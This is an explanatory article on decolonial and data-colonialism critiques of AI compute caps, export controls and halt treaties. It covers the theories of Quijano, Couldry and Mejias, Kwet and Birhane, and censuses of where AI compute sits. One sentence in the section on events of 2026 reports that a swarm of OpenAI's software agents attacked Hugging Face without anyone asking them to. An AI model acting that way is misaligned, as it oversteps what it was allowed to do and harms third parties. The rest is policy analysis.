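# Decolonial and data-colonialism critiques of AI compute limits, export controls and halt treaties

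## Compute and the proposals to limit it

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it, and very few firms make the chips, so governments and researchers have come to see controls on hardware as a practical way to regulate AI. Since 2022 they have enacted or proposed limits ranging from reporting duties for the largest projects to a worldwide ban on building systems beyond a stated level.

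Over much the same period, scholars and campaigners have described AI as a new form of colonialism that takes data, labour and minerals from poorer countries and leaves them dependent on richer ones. Critics who apply this view to compute limits argue that the limits lock in the lead of the countries and companies already ahead. The strength of this argument depends on the limit in question, because the limits work differently and restrict different people.

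### Training a model and running it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and says skilled people are needed to supply all three. The algorithm sets out what arithmetic to do on the data, and the chips do it. One arithmetic operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes.

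An AI model here means a neural network, a large set of connected, adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by passing very large amounts of text, images or other data through it and correcting the weights along the way. The FLOP required rise with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference and policy writers call deployment, takes far less computation for each answer, but a company can run a great many copies at once for years.

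An Nvidia H100, a chip that policy papers often use as a reference point, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 about three hundred years at full speed. A developer with ten thousand of them, working at half their rated speed, would finish in a little over three weeks.

Most of the proposed limits apply to training. They would not stop a country with too few chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) from using one that runs in a foreign data centre. Restrictions on chip sales affect both training and use, because the same hardware trains models and runs them. A country that cannot buy the chips loses some of its ability to do either at home.

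According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same amount of compute. If a limit is fixed at a given number of FLOP, more developers therefore reach it each year, and systems trained below it become more capable.

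### What makes chips governable

Proponents of regulating AI through its hardware argue that chips, as physical objects, are easier for governments to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues, a group drawn from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, set out this argument in February 2024, and later writers, including Ansari, have largely kept their version. A large training run can be detected because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Access is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Several stages of the supply chain also depend on a handful of firms, which between them design the chips, manufacture them, and build the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

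Because the supply of compute is concentrated in a few firms, a government can restrict supply to other countries only if it has one of those firms on its territory. Most governments have no such firm.

Besides restriction, Sastry and colleagues discussed using compute to see what developers are doing and to steer resources. Their examples of steering included redistributing AI development and deployment across countries, which would send compute to places that lack it. They also warned that careless compute governance could concentrate power, and advised regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

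Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute, and found that compute is hard to count. The compute rules that Europe and the United States had written relied on developers' own figures, which no one checked independently by technical means. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips but cannot be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies computing jobs has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would work better, but no working version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and a further four years to get it into enough machines.

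A regulator can already impose duties on firms that broadly comply. States that distrust each other also need a way to verify compliance, and for now they would have to rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies.

### Four instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. As Ansari describes it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The threshold does not forbid training such a model. The United States introduced its own reporting rule in October 2023 through an executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025.

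A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set threshold. The clearest worked example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The paper proposes to prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. This cap is below the estimated compute used to train two models that were already public when the paper was written. It cites estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Other designs build the limit into the hardware, with chips that stop working after a set number of operations or restrictions on how many chips an owner can link together.

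An export control is a state's rule on which foreign buyers may receive a good or technology. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, using measures of chip performance to define which chips were covered. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. The short-lived US diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted all countries into tiers.

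A halt treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop the development of AI beyond a stated level. Scher and colleagues propose one that would combine their cap with restrictions on research and inspections of large stocks of chips, to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that the treaty has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably arrive within a couple of years. Under their draft, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and sanctions those that refuse. They acknowledge that the political will for this does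 not exist.

The instruments differ most in whom they bind.

| Instrument | What brings someone under it | Whom it binds | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The size of a training run | Developers above that size, including foreign ones that offer the model in the jurisdiction | Enacted in the EU |
| Compute cap | The size of a training run | Everyone, though only developers near the ceiling would notice at first | Proposed |
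| Export control | The buyer's country | Buyers in named countries, by way of duties on the seller | Enacted in the US |
| Halt treaty | Work towards systems beyond the agreed level, or possession of many chips | Every country, including reluctant ones | Draft only |

A university laboratory that wanted to train a medical model with 10²¹ FLOP on 32 H100s would face no added duty under the European threshold, which is ten thousand times higher, and the run would also fall below a cap at 10²⁴. The American controls of 2022 and 2023 do not depend on the size of the run. A laboratory in Boston could buy the chips freely, but a seller would need a licence from Washington to supply a laboratory in Beijing. The halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict both laboratories equally. Their run is below the level that needs approval, but the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping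 more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

A compute cap immediately restricts the few companies that can already train at the ceiling, while for everyone else it restricts what they might do later. Whether this counts as equal treatment is one of the main points in dispute.

### Where matters stood at the end of 2026

Until the middle of 2026, the proposals to slow or stop frontier AI came mostly from outside the companies that build it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said the world lacked such tools. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies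 must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan is neither a cap nor a halt treaty. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that a coordinated version could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United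 States' lead in AI". The second remark is directly relevant to the charge that restrictions preserve an existing lead, because the head of a leading company presents keeping that lead as a merit of the plan.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call to slow development on the day the essay appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought that parts of the plan needed another look (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Altman made the most definite promise of the three, which was to take in embedded evaluators as Anthropic had. White also reports that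 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the American companies of fearmongering.

Governments did less than the companies had asked. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill in that headline, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence within the United States, pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require that department to seek international agreements. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September, the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. They signed nothing binding, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

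Four days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026) judged in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. No treaty capping or halting AI development was in force at the end of 2026.

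In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits on the leading companies to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict who may buy AI chips.

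## What critics mean when they call AI colonial

Most of the scholarship behind the word "colonial" is older than the compute limits that critics now apply it to. Its central idea comes from Latin American sociology around 2000. The best-known applications to data and AI began to appear in 2018, four years before the United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China. By 2025 the vocabulary had reached popular books such as Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, though *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, questions whether it explains much.

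The theorists disagree about who the new colonisers are, what they take and what would stop them, and these disagreements affect whether a critic has reason to oppose compute limits. A critic who objects to companies taking personal data has no obvious reason to oppose a ceiling on training runs, but one who objects to foreign ownership of data centres may have a strong reason to.

### Hierarchies that outlast colonial rule

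Much of the later work rests on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's concept of the coloniality of power. In *Coloniality of Power and Eurocentrism in Latin America*, Quijano (2000) described globalisation as the culmination of a process that began with the making of America and of a capitalist world order centred on Europe. He argued that one foundation of that order was the sorting of the world's people by race, a mental construct that came out of colonial experience. He held that this construct still pervades the exercise of world power, including its characteristic way of reasoning, which he called Eurocentrism.

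Quijano's "coloniality of power" is what remains of colonialism after the ruling power gives up the territory. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, summarise it as control over four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge together with people's sense of themselves. They mention the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted English to stop being the unquestioned language of teaching. By the time he wrote, colonial rule had ended and Kenyan institutions were keeping English in place themselves.

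A critic making this type of argument needs evidence that a present hierarchy continues a colonial one, but does not need to identify a coloniser with a plan. The concept is hard to define precisely because nearly every inequality between Europe or North America and the rest of the world has some colonial history behind it. The remedy is just as broad. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which dissolves colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which aims to undo colonial patterns in economics, language, culture and thought.

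### Human life as the resource

The communication scholars Couldry and Mejias moved the colonial comparison from territory to personal data in *Data colonialism* (2018). They argue that companies now appropriate human life by recording it, much as European powers once appropriated land. Their book *The Costs of Connection* followed in 2019.

Critics who call AI colonial mean it literally. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, define colonialism by its long-run function, which was to dispossess people of resources and make this seem normal, so that capitalism had new fuel for growth. They accept that the methods, intensity and scale have changed since the sixteenth century, but by their definition what companies do with data is still colonialism.

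A walk to work or a message to a friend yields no data until somebody arranges to record it, so Couldry and Mejias dislike the slogan "data is the new oil", which makes data sound like something lying in the ground. They use "data relations" to mean the arrangements between people and institutions that turn daily life into a steady supply of data. They expect these relations to become as ordinary as employment and to support the next stage of capitalism in a similar way.

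In their account, the companies that take people's data form a "social quantification sector". It includes device makers such as Apple and Samsung, platforms such as Facebook, data brokers such as Acxiom, firms such as Netflix and Uber that depend on customer data, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The critics count some non-Western companies as colonisers and most people in rich countries as colonised.

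In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) retell the theory for general readers with a formula from strategy video games: explore, expand, exploit, exterminate. "Exterminate" needs the most adjustment, since technology companies do not set out to kill their users. They extend it to the destruction of economic and social alternatives, citing the cheap British cotton that ruined spinners and weavers in India.

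They also compare an early version of Google Chrome's terms of service with the *Requerimiento* of 1513, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who did not speak it. In both cases, they argue, one side claimed legitimacy through language that the other could not follow. They add that nobody who declines Chrome's terms faces enslavement or death.

The book lists six similarities between the old colonialism and the new. The colonisers treat a resource as there for the taking, and they build a social order that entrenches the taking. States and corporations do this together. The environment suffers, a small elite gains at the expense of a large exploited population, and the colonisers excuse it all with a story about progress. Mejias and Couldry concede one large difference, that any number of parties can exploit the same data set without using it up, while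 land is limited.

With generative AI, the argument extends from people's behaviour to their culture. Google trained MusicLM, which composes music from written instructions, on 280,000 hours of recordings, and Mejias and Couldry doubt that the company paid to license them all. They see a corporation using what people have made to train a machine that will do the same work faster and more cheaply.

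They call for collective remedies, and wrote in 2019 that deleting an app achieves little because a change across society calls for a response on the same scale. They credited the European Union's 2018 data protection law with challenging the assumption that companies may process personal data as they please. But the law relies on consent, which means little when a company can combine data sets to infer things that nobody agreed to reveal. *Data Grab* proposes resistance within the existing system, against it and beyond it. They accept collecting data for good purposes but oppose using it purely for profit, without public control.

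### Ownership of the machines

Michael Kwet, a sociologist who wrote his doctorate on education technology in South Africa, is mainly concerned with who owns the infrastructure. His *Digital colonialism* defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He argues that the power to do this comes from control of software, hardware and network connections, which he calls the means of computation. American firms now own cloud data centres and own or lease capacity in undersea cables, much as European empires built railways and ports.

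Kwet's account of how this produces dependency begins with software. Programmers shared code widely until American copyright law made more of it private property. Free and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share, offered poorer countries a way around that restriction. He writes that Microsoft fought attempts by Peru and several African governments to adopt it.

Cloud computing then weakened free software as an alternative. A school that runs free software on its own computers can inspect and alter it. If the program runs on a company's servers, the school may still have the right to change the code, but the company controls the machine. The company also collects its users' data and trains better AI on it, which attracts more users and brings in more data. Poorer countries end up supplying data as the raw material and buying back the product, a position Kwet calls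 permanent dependency.

Kwet's main case is South African schools. Microsoft held contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments, and had trainers in the country to teach teachers its software. It also proposed that the national education department collect data on each user, starting in school and continuing into adulthood for those who kept their accounts. He expects pupils, including future programmers, who grow up with one company's products to keep preferring them.

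The theory also covers labour and minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries. A content moderator in India, who removes violent and sexual material from social media, could earn as little as $3,500 a year, even after a rise from $1,400.

Kwet defines the coloniser more narrowly than Couldry and Mejias do. He names American corporations and the American state, which he connects through intelligence sharing and contracts for police and military technology. He rejects the idea that the United States and China are equal digital empires, because most Chinese technology firms sold mainly at home. He cites estimates that, among the world's largest listed companies, American ones took 76 per cent of the profits in software and IT services and Chinese ones took 10 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about which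 countries control AI now, because they predate ChatGPT and describe the whole software business.

Kwet's remedy has become more ambitious over time. In a 2019 article in the journal *Race & Class*, he argued for decentralised technology under people's direct control. In *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (2022), he called for a "People's Tech" agenda and a socialist "Digital Tech Deal" to carry it out. In *Digital Degrowth* (2024), he combined the critique with degrowth, the view that humanity must use fewer material resources overall and radically redistribute wealth within and between countries.

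Of these theories, Kwet's bears most directly on compute, because he treats hardware itself as a source of power. His premises could support different conclusions about limits. One could use his case for degrowth to argue that rich countries should train fewer large models, or his case against dependency to argue that a limit is useless or even harmful if American firms still own the remaining machines.

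### Imported systems in Africa

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Abeba Birhane (2020) examines the AI systems that foreign companies bring to Africa and the assumptions that come with them. She argues that governments and brute force drove traditional colonialism, while corporations seeking profit drive algorithmic colonisation. These companies present their systems as technical solutions to social problems, and are often applauded for it. She writes that at a 2019 technology conference in Tangier, enthusiasm for the newest tools drowned out the few people who asked about harms.

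In 2016 Facebook announced that it would map the population density of most of Africa using satellite images, population data and image-recognition software. Birhane objects that the company treated the continent as open to data collection and that it appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. Its talk of humanitarian aid and of "connecting the unconnected" reminded her of the colonial claim to know what Africans need.

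Birhane's case against importing solutions is clearest in medicine. A study by Black and Richmond found that mammography, which is standard in rich countries, does not effectively reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there tend to be younger and to arrive with advanced disease, and treatment is scarce, so examinations by themselves or a clinician serve them better. The study does not cover software, but Birhane uses it to warn that a system designed around one population's needs may fail another's.

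Imports can also stunt local industry. She quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, which leaves its own programmers to write add-ons for foreign packages.

Birhane draws her most direct comparison with colonial profit from the Kenyan lending market. She argues that the industry profits by keeping poor people in debt. Lenders judge borrowers by data from their phones, such as browsing history and location. Two of the most prominent lending apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, reported a profit of $620 million in 2019 and paid it out as dividends. The Kenyan government owned 35 per cent of the company, the British firm Vodafone controlled 40 per cent, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held the rest. On those shares, much of the money went abroad, and the largest local beneficiary was the state.

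Two of her other examples fit the title only loosely. Kenya's national biometric identity scheme required applicants to have documents that some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to obtain, so it risked shutting them out of jobs and travel. In Johannesburg, the surveillance company Vumacam runs cameras with software that flags "unusual behaviour", and the people it flags are mostly black and often manual workers. Both are evidence that AI can reinforce divisions left by colonialism and apartheid, but the first scheme belonged to an African government and the second to a South African company, and neither needed a foreign government to impose it.

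Birhane says she is not rejecting AI, or even all AI from the West. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants. She wants Africans to develop technology for local communities, with legal safeguards and a central role for the people a system is most likely to harm. She mentions secure infrastructure for storing and sharing data, but not the processing power that local developers would need.

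### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind when they wrote *Decolonial AI* with Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. They want to give AI researchers a method for foreseeing harm. They argue that researchers who know how colonial power worked will recognise a harmful pattern before they build it into a system.

The paper divides the harms into three categories. One, algorithmic oppression, is the use of automated systems to extend the unjust subordination of one group and the privileges of another. The paper's examples include predictive policing in Delhi and courtroom software in the United States that draws on records of discriminatory policing.

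Algorithmic exploitation means that the AI industry takes unfair advantage of people, many of them already marginalised. It includes paying people poorly to label training data and testing unfinished systems in places with weak legal protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping" and ask why the company's conduct became an international scandal only after it had affected Western democracies.

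Algorithmic dispossession describes regulatory policies that concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority and deprive the majority of them. Unlike in the other two categories, the harm comes from rules as well as products. The category includes national AI policies, international standards, and development projects that treat AI as the answer to poverty but give the affected communities no control.

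The authors describe who holds power using the terms metropole, the centre of an empire, and periphery, the places it ruled. A metropole today may be a government or a technology company. The authors warn that this framing can reduce real lives to crude pairs such as "West and the rest", and that scholars should avoid claiming to speak for the oppressed.

Mohamed and colleagues' remedies are three ways of working, which they call tactics. The first is for researchers to examine the hidden assumptions in their technical work as they do it, rather than in a separate ethical review at the end. The second is to learn from the people AI affects. In one of the paper's examples, users exposed faults in software that scores comments for toxicity, and documented improvements followed in later versions. The third is to build political communities strong enough to shape, contest and reverse the use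 of AI. These tactics are milder than Kwet's programme because they would reform AI research and its institutions without taking the infrastructure out of private hands.

### Four kinds of complaint

The word "colonial" thus covers at least four complaints. None of the theorists divides them exactly this way, but the division is useful because each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy.

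| Complaint | What critics object to | Who presses it most | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Outsiders take data, labour, minerals or money and return too little | Couldry and Mejias | Fair payment and public control, or an end to the taking |
| Dependency | A country cannot obtain or run the technology without foreign suppliers | Kwet, Birhane | Local or shared ownership, and transfer of technology |
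| Exclusion from rule-making | Other governments, or companies, write the rules | Mohamed and colleagues | A say in the drafting that can change the result |
| One way of knowing | Foreign categories and values displace local ones | Quijano, Birhane | Systems that communities design for their own purposes |

Addressing one of these complaints can make another worse. A government that bars foreign companies from collecting its citizens' data reduces extraction, but it may lose the services that depend on that data without having a replacement. Similarly, restricting AI development might reduce demand for data, minerals and cheap labour, but also make it harder for poorer countries to build their own systems.

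The critics' premises therefore do not amount to a general case against limiting AI. Quijano, Birhane, and Mohamed and colleagues all published before the first American chip controls, so they were not writing about them. Applying their theories to those controls, or to later proposals for caps and treaties, means reasoning from their premises, and the conclusion depends on which complaint one starts from.

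### The case of data labelling in Kenya

Data labelling shows how the four complaints differ in practice. A chatbot learns from text that includes a great deal of violence and abuse. To make it less likely to repeat this material, developers pay people to read passages and mark the offensive ones, then use the marks in training. In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review of *Data Grab*, Arun (2025) recalls that poorly paid workers in Kenya did this labelling to make ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist.

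The complaint of extraction applies, because the client takes workers' labour and judgement. Someone who reads passages for a wage fits Mohamed and colleagues' category of exploitation, not Couldry and Mejias's core idea, the capture of daily life as data. Mohamed and colleagues call the situation complicated because outsourced labelling can bring economic development and flexible work, but can also mean very low pay and little attention to working conditions. Deciding which of these descriptions fits the work in Kenya would require knowing the wages, what else the workers could have earned, and how the reading affected their health.

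Whether the work creates dependency is a separate matter. Mohamed and colleagues point out that companies can move outsourced work across borders to wherever it is cheapest. A Kenyan labelling firm that relies on a foreign client could lose its contract to a firm elsewhere, and its workers, even if they had been well paid, would be left with neither the model nor the computers that trained it. The complaint would be weaker if labelling led to local AI companies, which researchers could check.

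The charge of exclusion from rule-making fits the Kenyan labellers less well. They follow instructions that someone else wrote, but so do most employees. Kenya sets its own laws on pay and safety, though they may be hard to enforce against a client abroad. The complaint becomes serious if the government keeps protections weak for fear of losing the work, or if Kenya has no part in drafting an international AI agreement that affects the labelling trade.

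The fourth complaint concerns the labels themselves. Someone has to decide what counts as violent, sexist or racist, and the client's categories may not match the labeller's. Arun notes that the workers improved ChatGPT in the world's dominant languages, and thinks the model is unlikely to be proficient in their own. That is a guess about performance, which can be tested in each language. More broadly, she finds the image of extraction misleading because data has no raw form, and compares recording data to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. This wider point would hold even if the model performed well, since a model could be fluent in Swahili and still use categories that its Kenyan users had no part in choosing.

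A limit on compute would directly change little of this. A cap on training runs would leave the labellers' wages and the client's categories as they were, unless it led companies to buy less labelling, in which case some workers would lose their jobs.

### From AI products to AI rules

Mohamed and colleagues had already applied the theory to international AI governance in 2020, asking whom the emerging norms protected and who had the power to spread them. Jobin and colleagues had reviewed AI ethics guidelines and found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented in the debate, which richer countries did most to shape. *Decolonial AI* treats this as a present-day case of metropoles setting standards for peripheries.

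Mohamed and colleagues raised the same concern about the AI principles issued in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. As partner countries adopt such guidelines, those who first wrote them gain an advantage, and the guidelines may not suit the needs or budgets of the countries that copy them. The researchers also saw a difficulty in well-meant help, because UN bodies were assisting countries such as Uganda and Ghana with AI policy while the international organisations behind such efforts were still based in the metropoles.

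Mohamed and colleagues' most concrete example comes from the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where several developing countries, including India, Indonesia and South Africa, declined to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows. Citing a single news report, they say the text did not reflect those countries' interests, concerns and priorities. They present the episode as a sign that the international system was undermining developing countries' agency.

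The episode also supports a different reading. As G20 members, India, Indonesia and South Africa could see what the declaration contained, and they declined to sign it. They did not get the text they wanted, but nobody forced the declaration on them. Most African states had no seat in the G20 in 2019, so they could not refuse to sign. The complaint of exclusion is stronger for them, and stronger still for rules that take effect without their signature, such as export controls. Png examined Southern participation in later work.

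Mohamed and colleagues define dispossession by a policy's effect, so a safety rule could count as dispossession whatever its purpose. A compute limit would count if it concentrated power, assets or rights in a minority and deprived the majority of them. Mohamed and colleagues did not discuss such limits, and their definition leaves open how to judge a rule whose first effect is to restrain the minority that already holds the power.

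## Where the world's AI compute is

A small minority of countries hosts most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Critics who say compute limits would freeze an existing lead assume a gap of this kind, and every count of the hardware shows one. The counts differ on how wide the gap is and which countries are behind, partly because cloud companies keep the number of chips in their data centres secret.

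### A census of cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI compute that anyone can rent. It covers six very large public cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China.

These companies divide their hardware into cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one area. Customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023 the researchers checked the companies' websites and customer interfaces to see which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They found the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). No provider offered the other two, which were versions Nvidia had designed to get round American restrictions on sales to China.

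The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, as did one region in the Netherlands and no others. Two thirds of China's regions had nothing newer than the V100.

The researchers then grouped countries by the best chip on offer:

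- **Compute North:** fifteen countries, besides the United States and China, with A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training.
- **Compute South:** thirteen countries with only V100s, which may be too slow for training but can run finished models.
- **Compute Desert:** everywhere else, including about 165 of the 193 members of the United Nations, with no AI chips for hire from these providers.

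The researchers chose the names "Compute North" and "Compute South" because the groups largely matched the Global North and Global South. By their count, India was the only Global South country in the Compute North, and Switzerland was the only Global North country in the Compute South.

Export controls explain why China had no H100s for hire, but not why most other countries had only old chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts and found more than one possible explanation. New chips may reach American data centres first and spread from there, in which case the gap should narrow. Alternatively, cloud companies may have built their strongest clusters near the first big AI developers, while developers elsewhere sent their training jobs to America because distance has little effect on a training run. In that case, the gap could persist even without a compute limit, so a limit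 would take less away from the countries that are behind.

### What the census misses

This count gives a region with a handful of chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands. None of the interviewees would or could say how many chips each region had, though they generally expected American regions to have more of any given chip. Later estimates suggest that leaving out quantities matters a great deal. China had more AI regions than the United States in 2023, yet Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips.

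The census also covered only Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and that almost four-fifths of Google's share came from chips it designs itself.

The census also omits government machines and private clusters, such as those Meta builds for its own models. It places Finland in the Compute Desert, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues point to LUMI, a public European supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, with 11,912 chips designed by AMD. They also acknowledge that they recorded where the machines were but did not consider the nationality of the companies that ran them.

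### Newer figures

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) addressed the question of nationality in their second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, which used data from the end of 2024. They added three European providers, which brought their sample to about 70 per cent of the global market. They found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America that had any, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru had also offered V100s, so either the providers withdrew those ageing chips or the second census applied a stricter standard.

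American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a New York Times article on the results, reprinted in the NZ Herald (Satariano and Mozur 2025).

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* covers a broader category, co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own servers. Most of those servers are used for things other than AI, and the United States has a much smaller share of them than of AI compute.

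| What the researchers measured | Date | United States | China | Rest of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | End of 2024 | 26 | 22 | 84 | ITPro |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by operator's nationality | End of 2024 | 87 | 39 | 6 | Satariano and Mozur |
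| AI supercomputer performance, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Co-location data-centre capacity, by location | June 2025 | Nearly 40% | 7% | More than half | World Bank |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Unknown, since the remainder includes other US firms | Epoch AI |

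The five American companies in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. It still considered the American lead fragile, because electricity, permits and political opposition were slowing construction at home.

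Data-centre capacity is also concentrated in high-income countries, which had 77 per cent of co-location capacity in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16 per cent of the world's people, had about 1 per cent of the capacity. These figures probably overstate poorer countries' share of AI compute, because advanced AI chips are more concentrated than ordinary servers.

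### The claim that two countries control 90 per cent

In July 2026 two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement ahead of a UN meeting on AI governance. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). In the statement, published by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026), they wrote that a handful of American and Chinese corporations "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity". They gave no source for this figure, and the Forum had not used it in its May submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

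The figure most likely comes from the second census, by way of the New York Times. Satariano and Mozur wrote in June 2025 that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and credited "the Oxford data and other research". This is consistent with the census, in which American and Chinese companies ran 126 of the 132 regions, or 95 per cent.

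That share counts every region equally, whatever its size, and covers only nine providers. Six of the nine were American or Chinese, so the share was bound to be high.

Some later writers dropped the qualifications. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* kept close to the original wording, but the consulting firm Deloitte, citing the New York Times, changed it to 90 per cent of "all AI compute". The coalitions' version is about capacity, which the census did not measure, and control, which involves more than operating a data centre.

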